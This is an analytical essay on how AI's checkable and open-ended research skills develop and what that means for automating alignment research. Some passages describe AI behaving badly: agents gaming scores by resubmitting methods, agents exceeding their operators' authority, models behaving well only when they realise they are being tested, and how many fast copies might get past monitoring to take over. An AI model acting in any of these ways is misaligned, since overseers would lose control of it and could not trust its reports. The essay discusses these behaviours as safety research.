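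On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work, even Fable fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. A score that counts only finished tasks can hide a lot of progress, then make it look like a sudden breakthrough after years of failure. If a task has 14 independent requirements, a model that meets each one 70% of the time completes the whole task in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 90% per requirement it completes 23%, and at 98% it completes 75%.

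In an informal experiment, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment in which two programs debate what digit an image shows. Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts would have given a verifier nothing to reward, so the task would have looked unsuitable for RLVR in 2023.

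Research taste could be improving in the same hidden way. But this was a single coding task with a known solution, and it could be checked against a list of requirements. Nobody has a similar list for choosing a good research problem.

Baig and colleagues measure judgement more directly with a test of research taste. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models at general agent tasks. These results are consistent with a widening gap, but each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a model could have improved from 50% to 58% without the test showing it. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals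 that addressed different research questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with experienced researchers.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, gives the most pessimistic reading of real research work in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He used OpenAI's records of what its researchers asked agents to do between January and July 2026. The agents succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the success rate was 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that the July figure was about the same as that for the whole period. Based on benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, which are 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

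OpenAI, however, says that success rates generally increased over the same months for tasks of several lengths. Both accounts could be true if agents got better at finishing tasks with help but no better at finishing them alone. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide progress, or stepped in to save time when an agent would eventually have finished alone.

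Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do unaided in a real laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the gap between checkable and open-ended skill, because OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks where the company could establish the true outcome, and because very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### Forecasts of automated research

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect progress on verifiable tasks to make AI systems more efficient but not to produce broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Even if agents overcome their weakness at open-ended research, a shortage of computing power or of data from real-world experiments might still hold progress back. Ord has similar doubts. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, and the first two are treating AI research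 as just hill-climbing and as just programming.

OpenAI, by contrast, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. If people kept choosing the research priorities, OpenAI could meet this target with the gap as wide as it is today, and Kapoor and Narayanan could still be right. Clark's forecast conflicts with theirs more directly. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that he sees a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

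METR's report led several forecasters to expect automated research sooner. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the biggest influence on its new forecasts, so those forecasts depend heavily on an index of checkable tasks. Yet Mowshowitz notes that much of the discussion treats research taste as the main remaining limit on AI. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

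The early dates for automated AI research could still be right even if AI's research taste doesn't improve. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, running an enormous number of cheap experiments might make up for being mediocre at choosing them. Automated AI research could then arrive while the gap is still wide, and it would probably improve checkable skills first.

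### Observations that would tell the courses apart

Naam's estimate allows a rough test of whether the gap is changing. Anthropic says that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If agents' unaided work on real research tasks improved at the same rate, the length of task they complete 80% of the time would grow from 15 minutes in July 2026 to 2 hours in July 2027. If the benchmark trend continues and the mix of tasks doesn't change, a figure near 2 hours would mean that the gap, measured in doublings, had persisted.

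The table gives this test and four others. Results between the two columns would favor a persisting gap.

| Observation | Would count for closing | Would count for widening |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real research tasks that agents complete unaided 80% of the time, in July 2027 | Well over 2 hours | Still close to 15 minutes |
| Shadow evaluations repeated with new models | Reviewers accept most papers, and agents start over when an approach fails | Reviewers keep rejecting papers for the same failures while benchmark scores rise |
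| A larger version of the research taste test | Models match the researchers' 77% | New models still score near 50% |
| Shops and cafés run by AI for several years | They compete successfully with businesses run by people | They keep losing money through poor strategy while coding agents improve |
| A frontier model tested on open-ended work before and after long training on checkable tasks alone | Open-ended skill improves more than checkable skill | Open-ended skill soon stops improving |

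Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly, so those results may come first. The last test would be the most informative about transfer because it leaves out training aimed at open-ended weaknesses. Outsiders can rarely run it, but Wiblin suspects the labs may already know more about this from their own experiments than they have published.

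## Which skills does AI need to help alignment, and which make it dangerous?

A model that is superhuman at checkable tasks but mediocre at open-ended ones could do some alignment research very well and the rest badly. It could also do serious harm, because some dangerous skills are checkable. Whether people can use such a model safely depends partly on which of its abilities develop first.

In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" of AI capability. AI systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve how humanity handles AI risk, provided people can get them to use that ability, but they have no workable way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. For alignment research alone, the sweet spot runs from the point where AI becomes substantially useful for the research to the point where people can no longer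 manage its risk.

The upper edge depends on the precautions as well as the AI. Better computer security or closer monitoring can raise it without changing the models, and AI can help with both.

Carlsmith thinks the band is a natural place to slow AI development down. A pause before the lower edge mostly gives human researchers more time, while a pause inside the band also gives them a great deal of AI labour. A pause above the upper edge means working with systems that could already take over. He allows for slowing down before the band, since practising restraint early might make it easier later. He also accepts that the band may not exist, or may be so narrow that companies making fast progress pass straight through it.

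### Two scales instead of one

Carlsmith draws capability as a single scale, but in an earlier essay in the same series calls this a highly simplified toy model and notes that capability is "extremely multi-dimensional". Developers therefore have to avoid unsafe combinations of capabilities rather than stay below a single threshold.

Suppose one model scores 90 out of 100 for checkable skill and 30 for open-ended skill, while another scores 60 for both. Both average 60, so a single scale would rank them equally. But the first model could be past the upper edge because of its hacking skill and still be below the lower edge for research that needs judgement. The table describes the extremes.

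| | Weak open-ended skill | Strong open-ended skill |
|---|---|---|
| Weak checkable skill | Little help and little danger | Can advise on what to study, but people have to run the experiments; could mislead the people it advises |
| Strong checkable skill | Can run experiments and improve measured results; dangerous where the harmful task is itself checkable | Can run whole research programmes; could also plan and carry out harm on its own |

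Carlsmith worries that AI will acquire the skills needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate the building of more capable AI. That would happen if progress in capability came mostly from checkable work while progress in safety depended on judgement.

### Alignment research with a number to improve

In a later essay, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which researchers have to interpret their experiments but can test their interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual research can't be tested this way, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. In alignment, it includes working out dangers nobody has observed yet, criticizing methods nobody can try yet, and deciding whether the evidence shows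 that a system is safe.

The boundary between checkable and open-ended questions moves over time. Whether an AI might pretend to share its developers' aims was once a purely theoretical question, but researchers can now test parts of it experimentally.

Agents can already do some of the work that has a number to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents ten known failures to fix, one at a time. They included deception, flattery, inventing facts, leaking private information and obeying harmful requests in disguise. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked as follows:

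1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five researcher agents each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. Another model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result.
5. The scores went onto a shared leaderboard, and the agents tried again, for up to 48 hours.

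Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the distance to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method does poorly on any one of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is 32%. If it makes no improvement on one benchmark, the combined score is zero.

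According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The agents had therefore learned more than how to pass particular tests, though the models they trained had only about 2 to 7 billion weights.

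In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had closed 65% of the distance, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If weaker models can align somewhat stronger ones, developers can get help from AI that is still within the band. But Sonnet was optimizing the Petri score itself, so this trial has no equivalent of the unseen benchmark.

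### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

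Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between the researchers and the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Each researcher submitted a proposal, which the team carried out and scored. The agents saw the score of every attempt and could fix what had gone wrong. The scoring rule increased this advantage, because an idea that helped on three benchmarks but failed on a fourth scored zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

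The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation shifted each score by about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

Anthropic's published comparison for deception also exaggerates the difference, because it contrasts the agents' 85% with the 20% average for proposals from six human researchers. By Anthropic's own account, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

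The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through known kinds of methods far more cheaply than people can, but not that they have better ideas. To test whether their ideas are better, the team could have scored only each agent's first attempt, or given the human researchers the same 48 hours of feedback.

In another comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Human direction therefore seems to add little once somebody has defined the failure and built the tests, at least when the agents can read published human research.

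### What a measured target leaves open

People had already identified flattery and deception as problems, built benchmarks for them, and invented most of the methods that the agents improved. On flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals were versions of one published technique. A danger that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

Some known dangers are also hard to test for quickly. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

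Even with a full set of good scores, someone still has to decide whether the next model is safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this decision involves at least two tasks that people judge badly. One is working out how much a test result shows about behaviour that nobody can safely test, such as what a model would do if it had a real chance to seize power. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

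Suppose a model passes five tests, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the tests fail independently, a dangerous model passes all five only 0.03% of the time. But suppose all five depend on the model not realizing that it is being tested, and there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model realizes this and behaves well throughout. Even if the 20% figure is right for each test, a dangerous model then passes all five at least 10% of the time, about 300 times as often as if the tests were independent.

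Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect AI research to contain errors that people find harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, an agent testing a model for hidden disloyalty might give the test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model.

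In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment they might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Even a loyal AI researcher could make these errors, so checking its loyalty wouldn't solve the problem.

Work with measurable results can still help indirectly. Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could test ways of supervising AI and show how models behave on tasks that nobody can grade. People could use both kinds of results to evaluate conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, agents like Anthropic's could do much of the work needed to build one, but otherwise they could keep getting better scores without bringing that goal much closer.

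### The skills needed to take over the research

How skilled AI must be to help with alignment also depends on how much of the research people want to hand over. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe the most demanding case in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even when it may not be trustworthy. In this case, which they call deferring, AI systems do virtually all the work of building safe successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions.

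The abilities that Greenblatt and Stastny think AI is most likely to lack are nearly all open-ended. The AI has to make progress on messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety problems, judge well where feedback is poor or absent, and make strategic choices, such as when to build a more capable successor. They suggest the level of top human experts as a reasonable target, but say that nobody really knows what level is enough.

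They would hand the work to an AI only slightly more capable than the work requires, because smarter systems are harder to supervise and more likely to be scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of their own. The AI wouldn't have to match experts at everything, since strengths in some areas could make up for weaknesses in others. People could also keep making the strategic decisions for a while and hand over the rest.

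How skilled AI must be to help with alignment therefore depends on the task. Anthropic's agents seem to be skilled enough to improve a measured score. The evidence is mixed for ordinary experimental research, since agents in the shadow evaluations did the engineering well but wrote papers that reviewers rejected. Nobody has shown that any model meets Greenblatt and Stastny's standard for a full handover.

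Testing for that standard is difficult because checking a conceptual project that takes years might take a human expert almost as long. One of their suggestions is to use conceptual research that organizations have done but never published, much as the shadow evaluations used unpublished papers. Evaluators could see whether a model reaches similar findings or improves on them, though the original findings might be wrong.

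Greenblatt and Stastny also consider a possibility that would leave no safe range for a full handover. The work might require an AI to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could also train on far more material than any person could absorb in a lifetime, so it might soon be far beyond human level in many fields. They guess that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident.

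### Dangerous skills that a program can check

Some of the skills that make AI dangerous are well suited to RLVR. Computer hacking is the clearest case, because a program can check whether an attacker has gained access to a practice network, and the network can be reset after every attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The best result was initially three complete attacks in ten runs, and later six in ten. With so few runs, the increase could easily be luck. But even completing three in ten would require a model to succeed at each step about 96% of the time, if every step were equally hard and the model couldn't recover from mistakes. Completing six would require about 98%.

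Attacking a simulated network differs from attacking a well-defended company, which may have staff watching for intruders. In September 2026, however, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, seven months after first treating a model as "High". The designation is OpenAI's own judgement, and it doesn't mean that Astra could disempower humanity. But OpenAI considered the danger serious enough to keep the full capability from most users, while its models' ability to choose research problems remained largely untested.

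The same skill also helps defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a program can report it to someone who will repair it, which makes later attacks harder and raises the upper edge. The outcome depends on who uses the skill first and how quickly people install the repairs.

Other dangerous skills are harder to check. An AI trying to take power might have to hide its intentions for months, win the help of people who could turn against it, and choose the right moment to act. It would get little practice at the whole plan, because people would probably shut it down after a serious failed attempt. The persuasion skill that models showed with donors would help with only part of this.

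### How far weak strategy limits the harm

Weak strategic skill should therefore make a successful AI takeover less likely, but it protects much less against smaller disasters. A criminal group or a government can supply the plan and use the model only for the technical work. An agent can also cause damage without a long-term plan. In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded the authority their operators had given them, in some cases affecting outside organizations.

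Running many fast copies of a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that rate, each copy would do more than 12 years of human work in three months. If a task allows repeated attempts, even a model that is poor at strategy may eventually succeed with that much labour.

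Whether it does depends heavily on the cost of failure. Suppose each attempt at some harmful act has a 1% chance of success. If failures go unnoticed, 300 attempts succeed at least once 95% of the time. Now suppose each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the whole effort. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9%

however many copies take part. If half of all failures raise the alarm, it falls to 2%. Monitoring is thus most effective against an AI that has to rely on trial and error. A better strategist would need fewer attempts and would avoid the ones most likely to attract attention.

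Running more copies of an AI also helps less with judgement than with labour. If 101 independent advisers each make the right choice 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. This limits how much extra copies help with either conspiring or safety research.

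Teams of agents may also behave worse than single agents. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Testing one agent alone could therefore overestimate how skilled AI can become before it is dangerous.

Greenblatt and Stastny note that a takeover might not require every skill needed to fully automate safety work. They think it unlikely that a takeover would come first, but can't rule it out. An AI that is very good at hacking but has poor judgement might find an opportunity to take over that requires little planning, yet be useless for deciding whether a new model is safe. In that case, there would be no range of capability in which AI could fully automate safety work but not take over.

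### Too smart or too weak

Some critics think the band is empty for a more general reason, a position Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot view". They argue that any AI able to solve alignment would also be able to rebel. It would have to spend the equivalent of years studying what goals AI systems have and why, so it would surely notice if its own goals conflicted with its developers' instructions. The intelligence needed for the research, combined with speed and many copies, would probably also be enough to escape human control.

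Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replies that his plans don't rely on the AI failing to notice that it is misaligned. He expects people can get useful work out of such a system anyway. This approach, known as AI control, uses monitoring and restricted access to stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage.

Greenblatt partly accepts the objection. He doesn't claim that AI systems too weak to rebel could fully automate safety research, because an AI that people had handed everything over to would be able to take over almost by definition. But he thinks weaker systems under control could do a lot of helpful work, including helping to align the first systems that people do hand the research over to.

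He also disputes the assumption that those later systems would be misaligned. They would need to accept correction and sincerely try to do what people intended, even on tasks that nobody can check, but they wouldn't need perfect human values. He thinks this kind of alignment could be much easier to achieve in an AI only slightly better than top human experts than in a vastly superhuman one.

The critics answer that nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong, and that if people did know, they wouldn't need an AI to solve alignment for them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an AI can be partly aligned and much safer as a result. Greenblatt thinks it can, while the critics expect partial alignment to make almost no difference until the problem is very nearly solved.

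The objection is much stronger against a complete handover than against more limited help. Anthropic's agents are a counterexample to any claim that AI must be able to overthrow humanity before it can contribute to alignment. They found effective training methods while another model checked their code. Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

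Control, however, works best where people can check the result. If a disloyal agent claims to have reduced deception, an evaluator can test the trained model on questions the agent has never seen. But if the agent argues that a danger isn't worth studying, a reviewer can judge only the argument itself, and a subtle error could pass as an honest difference of opinion. Shlegeris's reply is therefore more convincing for work with measurable results than for conceptual research, where people would have to trust the AI's intentions as well as its judgement.

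## How would each course of the gap move the edges of the band?

AI can help with conceptual alignment research only once it has enough open-ended skill, and only for as long as people can manage its risk. The length of that period depends on how fast open-ended skill grows and on which of the AI's skills becomes dangerous first. A toy model can calculate this length for a gap that widens, persists or closes. Its numbers are all invented, so its answers in years aren't forecasts and only show which changes would lengthen or shorten the period.

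### A toy model with invented numbers

Let t be the number of years from the start. The invented assumptions are:

- Checkable skill starts at 90 points and gains 15 a year, so it is 90 + 15t.
- Open-ended skill starts at 40 points and gains r a year, so it is 40 + rt. The rate r is 6 if the gap widens, 15 if it persists and 30 if it closes.
- AI becomes useful for conceptual alignment research when its open-ended skill reaches 60.
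- Risk becomes unmanageable when open-ended skill reaches 75 or checkable skill reaches a limit L. With weak safeguards L is 120, and with strong ones it is 180.

Safeguards are precautions such as computer security and monitoring. The gap starts at 50 points. Two years later it is 68 points if it widens, 50 if it persists and 20 if it closes.

The length of the period follows in four steps:

1. Conceptual help starts when 40 + rt = 60, which is after 20/r years.
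2. Open-ended skill becomes unmanageable when 40 + rt = 75, which is after 35/r years.
3. Checkable skill becomes unmanageable when 90 + 15t = L. That takes 30/15 = 2 years with weak safeguards and 90/15 = 6 years with strong ones.
4. The period ends when either skill becomes unmanageable, so its length is the earlier of those two dates minus the date when conceptual help starts.

| Invented example, in years | Widening (r = 6) | Persisting (r = 15) | Closing (r = 30) |
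|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual help starts | 20/6 = 3.33 | 20/15 = 1.33 | 20/30 = 0.67 |
| Open-ended skill becomes unmanageable | 35/6 = 5.83 | 35/15 = 2.33 | 35/30 = 1.17 |
| Checkable skill becomes unmanageable, weak safeguards | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checkable skill becomes unmanageable, strong safeguards | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Period with weak safeguards** | None: 2 comes before 3.33 | 2 − 1.33 = 0.67 | 1.17 − 0.67 = 0.5 |
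| **Period with strong safeguards** | 5.83 − 3.33 = 2.5 | 2.33 − 1.33 = 1.0 | 1.17 − 0.67 = 0.5 |

A widening gap gives the longest period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous if safeguards are strong, and no such period if they are weak. When open-ended skill grows slowly, it takes 3.33 years to become useful and another 2.5 years to become dangerous. But checkable skill has already reached 140 by the time open-ended skill is useful, so a widening gap lengthens the period only if people can hold off the dangers of checkable skill in the meantime.

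If the gap closes, stronger safeguards against checkable skill make no difference. Open-ended skill becomes unmanageable first, when checkable skill is only 107.5.

### Work that can start at once

Anthropic's agents already do some alignment work with a measurable result, so in the toy model this work is available from the start, without waiting for open-ended skill to reach 60. If the gap widens, it can continue for 2 years with weak safeguards and 5.83 years with strong ones.

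Some of that work could go into the safeguards. Suppose the gap widens and the limit on checkable skill starts at 120 but rises by g points a year. Checkable skill then reaches the limit after 30/(15 − g) years. If g is 6, that takes 3.33 years, which is when conceptual help starts. If g is 8, it takes 4.29 years, which allows almost a year of conceptual help. If g is 10, the safeguards hold for 6 years, long enough to cover the full 2.5 years of conceptual help.

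Smaller improvements can still prevent harm and give people more time for measurable work, but they don't bring any conceptual help within the band.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The most important assumption is the distance between useful and dangerous open-ended skill. If risk became unmanageable at 65 instead of 75, the period with strong safeguards would shrink to 10 months with a widening gap, 4 months with a persisting one and 2 months with a closing one. At 60 or below, there would be no such period on any course, and the band would be empty, as some critics think it is.

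The skill level the research requires also matters. If the gap widened but people could divide conceptual work so that an open-ended skill of 50 was enough, help would start after 1.67 years. Even weak safeguards would then leave a 4-month period.

The toy model also treats the two dangers as separate, but an AI that hacks very well and plans fairly well might be unmanageable before it reaches either limit. Suppose people also lose control when the two skills add up to 200. With a widening gap, the sum is 130 + 21t, which reaches 200 after 3.33 years. Conceptual help starts at that same point, so the 2.5-year period disappears. The periods for a persisting and a closing gap stay the same, because open-ended skill reaches 75 no later than the sum reaches 200. The advantage of a widening gap therefore depends on weak strategy limiting the harm that strong technical skill can do.

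Constant growth is a simplification, but it has some support. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index of AI capability has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. That index uses a different scale, so it is a coincidence that 14 is close to the invented 15 points. If automated research made both skills grow twice as fast, every period would be half as long.

AI could still do a lot of work in a short period, because it could run dozens of times faster than people. The people checking that work wouldn't get any faster, and Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research expect human understanding and verification to be the main bottleneck before a full handover. The half-year that a closing gap allows might therefore be far too short for people to supervise the work, even if it gives the AI plenty of time to do it.

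### Training the lagging skills on purpose

The toy model uses one number for all open-ended skill, so anything that brings conceptual help sooner also brings danger sooner. But the judgement needed to criticize an alignment argument isn't identical to the skill needed to deceive a company's security team. Some researchers therefore want to improve the skills that safety work needs faster than the dangerous ones, an approach called differential acceleration. *LLMs for Alignment Research* argues that making language models comparatively more useful for safety than for capabilities work should be a safety priority.

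Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to be able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones. This would reduce the small chance that AI becomes able to take over before it can do the safety work. It would also let people hand the work to an AI that is weaker in other respects. They particularly want it to be weak at opaque general reasoning, which people can't read, because skill at it makes hidden misalignment more likely. The AI would also have more time to work before other risks arrive, such as a rival's less safe system, and would work faster without a weak skill holding it back.

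They also consider pushing a few narrow skills far beyond human level. For a research programme based on formal mathematics, that could mean an AI extraordinarily good at proofs and the relevant branches of mathematics. They think this might speed up the work a lot without adding as much risk. RLVR is well suited to training such skills, but the benefit is limited because other parts of the work soon become the bottleneck.

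For skills that are harder to check, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several kinds of training:

- A developer could use tasks that need good judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting, or games in which the player has to act with a poor understanding of the situation.
- It could build tasks very close to the skill it wants and pay for expensive human grading.
- It could run experiments to find out which kinds of training improve that skill, including surprising ones, and then do much more of them.

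Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that companies will do enough of this for commercial reasons. Customers quickly notice bad code, but few would notice that an AI is poor at anticipating new safety problems. A company might find it easier to keep training on checkable tasks and rely on the skills transferring to other work. AI could then become specialized in AI research and a few profitable jobs, and be of little use for safety until it was extremely capable. But they expect commercial work to solve a reasonable fraction of the problem, since many valuable jobs are moderately hard to check.

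### How much spillover would cancel the benefit

The toy model can show what differential acceleration has to achieve. Suppose the gap is widening, and special training raises the growth of conceptual skill from 6 to 12 points a year. Conceptual help then starts after 20/12 = 1.67 years instead of 3.33. If a share s of the extra growth spills over into dangerous strategic skill, that skill grows by 6 + 6s points a year and becomes unmanageable after 35/(6 + 6s) years. These numbers are invented too.

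| Spillover into dangerous strategic skill | Strategic skill becomes unmanageable | Period with weak safeguards | Period with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 5.83 years | None | 2.5 years |
| None | 5.83 years | 0.33 years | 4.17 years |
| 40% | 4.17 years | 0.33 years | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 2.92 years | 0.33 years | 1.25 years |

With strong safeguards, the training lengthens the period if less than 40% of the gain spills over, and shortens it if more does. With weak safeguards, the training creates a period of 4 months however much spills over, because checkable skill determines when it ends. But this period would disappear if the training also sped up AI research enough to raise the growth of checkable skill from 15 to 18 points a year, because checkable skill would then become unmanageable after 1.67 years.

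### Making AI a better strategist

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposes a different target, strategic competence, in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). He previously wanted to make AI better at philosophy so that it could help align its successors, but he now thinks this may be too hard. An AI with good strategic judgement might recognize that it isn't good enough at alignment or philosophy to improve itself safely. It could then advise people to pause AI development and help them arrange the pause.

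Dai thinks strategy may be much easier to train than philosophy. Both offer little feedback and depend on human evaluation, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is. High-level strategy also builds on lower-level strategic skills that are easier to train. Self-play and simulations could plausibly teach some of these.

He prefers this to having AI refuse to work on more capable AI. Refusing takes strategic judgement that the AI may not have, and many people who could refuse such work don't. A company could also treat refusal as a fault and train it away. An AI that openly advises people would leave the decision to them.

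Unlike differential acceleration, a pause would help by stopping both skills from growing. In the toy model with a closing gap, open-ended skill is at 70 and checkable skill at 105 after one year, and both are still manageable even with weak safeguards. A two-year pause starting then would extend the period of conceptual help from half a year to 2.5 years.

Dai acknowledges that his proposal is dangerous if the AI isn't aligned, because better strategy could help it take over. He therefore recommends it only to people who are fairly confident that AI near human level will be aligned but worry about what comes later.

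Several commenters on Dai's post expect strategic skill to improve along with general capability, in which case deliberate training would add little. Another points out that plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is unwise but can't coordinate to stop it. Good advice from AI would help them coordinate only if people trusted it and companies hadn't trained their AI to play down the risks.

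### Why critics prefer to work on alignment directly

Critics of differential acceleration argue that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI research in general. AI is unreliable when nobody can supply a correct answer, and it reasons badly about messy questions. Fixing those weaknesses would help companies build more powerful AI sooner. That would leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how other countries use their computing power.

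Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but they try to limit it by focusing on narrower skills such as philosophy and good judgement. They mostly advise against improving AI's general usefulness, because success would clearly speed up AI progress. For the same reason, they advise against early work on AI's ability to run enormous projects by itself, even though a full handover would eventually need it.

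The critics doubt that anyone can keep the gains so narrow. Their example is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to encourage reflection. It improved results on many kinds of tasks, and the critics think it also encouraged the development of reasoning models. A technique that made AI better at philosophy might also improve its judgement about which AI experiments to run. Even if it didn't, someone else could adapt it to do so.

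This is a serious problem for Greenblatt and Stastny, because their plan relies on transfer. They think it very likely that training an AI nearly capable enough for a handover would produce substantial transfer between different kinds of tasks. They would need that transfer to improve conceptual safety research more than it improves dangerous strategy or general AI research. That could happen, but they offer no experiment showing that it would.

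Supporters sometimes reply that a small group is unlikely to advance general AI when companies are spending so much on it. Critics answer that if companies have already found all the easy improvements, a small group will probably struggle to improve conceptual reasoning too, and that finding an easy improvement they have neglected could speed up the companies' own work as well.

The critics' other main objection is that a lack of trust limits what AI can do for alignment more than a lack of skill does. Today's AI flatters users and sometimes breaks its developers' rules, so people couldn't rely on its conceptual research even if it were brilliant. The critics also expect the missing skills to arrive by the time they matter, either as AI becomes more capable or because companies want AI with better research taste. They conclude that effort spent on alignment itself would do more good.

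Greenblatt and Stastny agree that skill isn't enough, and they discuss improving alignment alongside it. They mostly assume that other work will deal with scheming. They think that, on the current path, somewhat more of the risk comes from handing work to AI that isn't aligned, wise or competent enough than from handing it to AI that is scheming. For a careful developer with several months to spare, they expect scheming to be most of the remaining risk. The case for training the lagging skills therefore seems weaker for the most careful developers.

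The two goals also overlap, because handing over to an AI that is less capable in other ways reduces the risk of scheming too. Both sides acknowledge that alignment work still speeds up AI somewhat, because AI that follows instructions more faithfully is more useful for every kind of research.

### Does conceptual skill come with general capability?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), who want to improve AI's conceptual reasoning, provide some evidence in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of short arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and human experts rated how good each critique was. Experts can often agree on whether an objection works, even though the conclusions of such arguments may be impossible to verify.

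One argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is wrong because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that all her moral beliefs are true. On a scale from 0 to 1, two experts rated the critique's strength 0 and a third rated it 0.1, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

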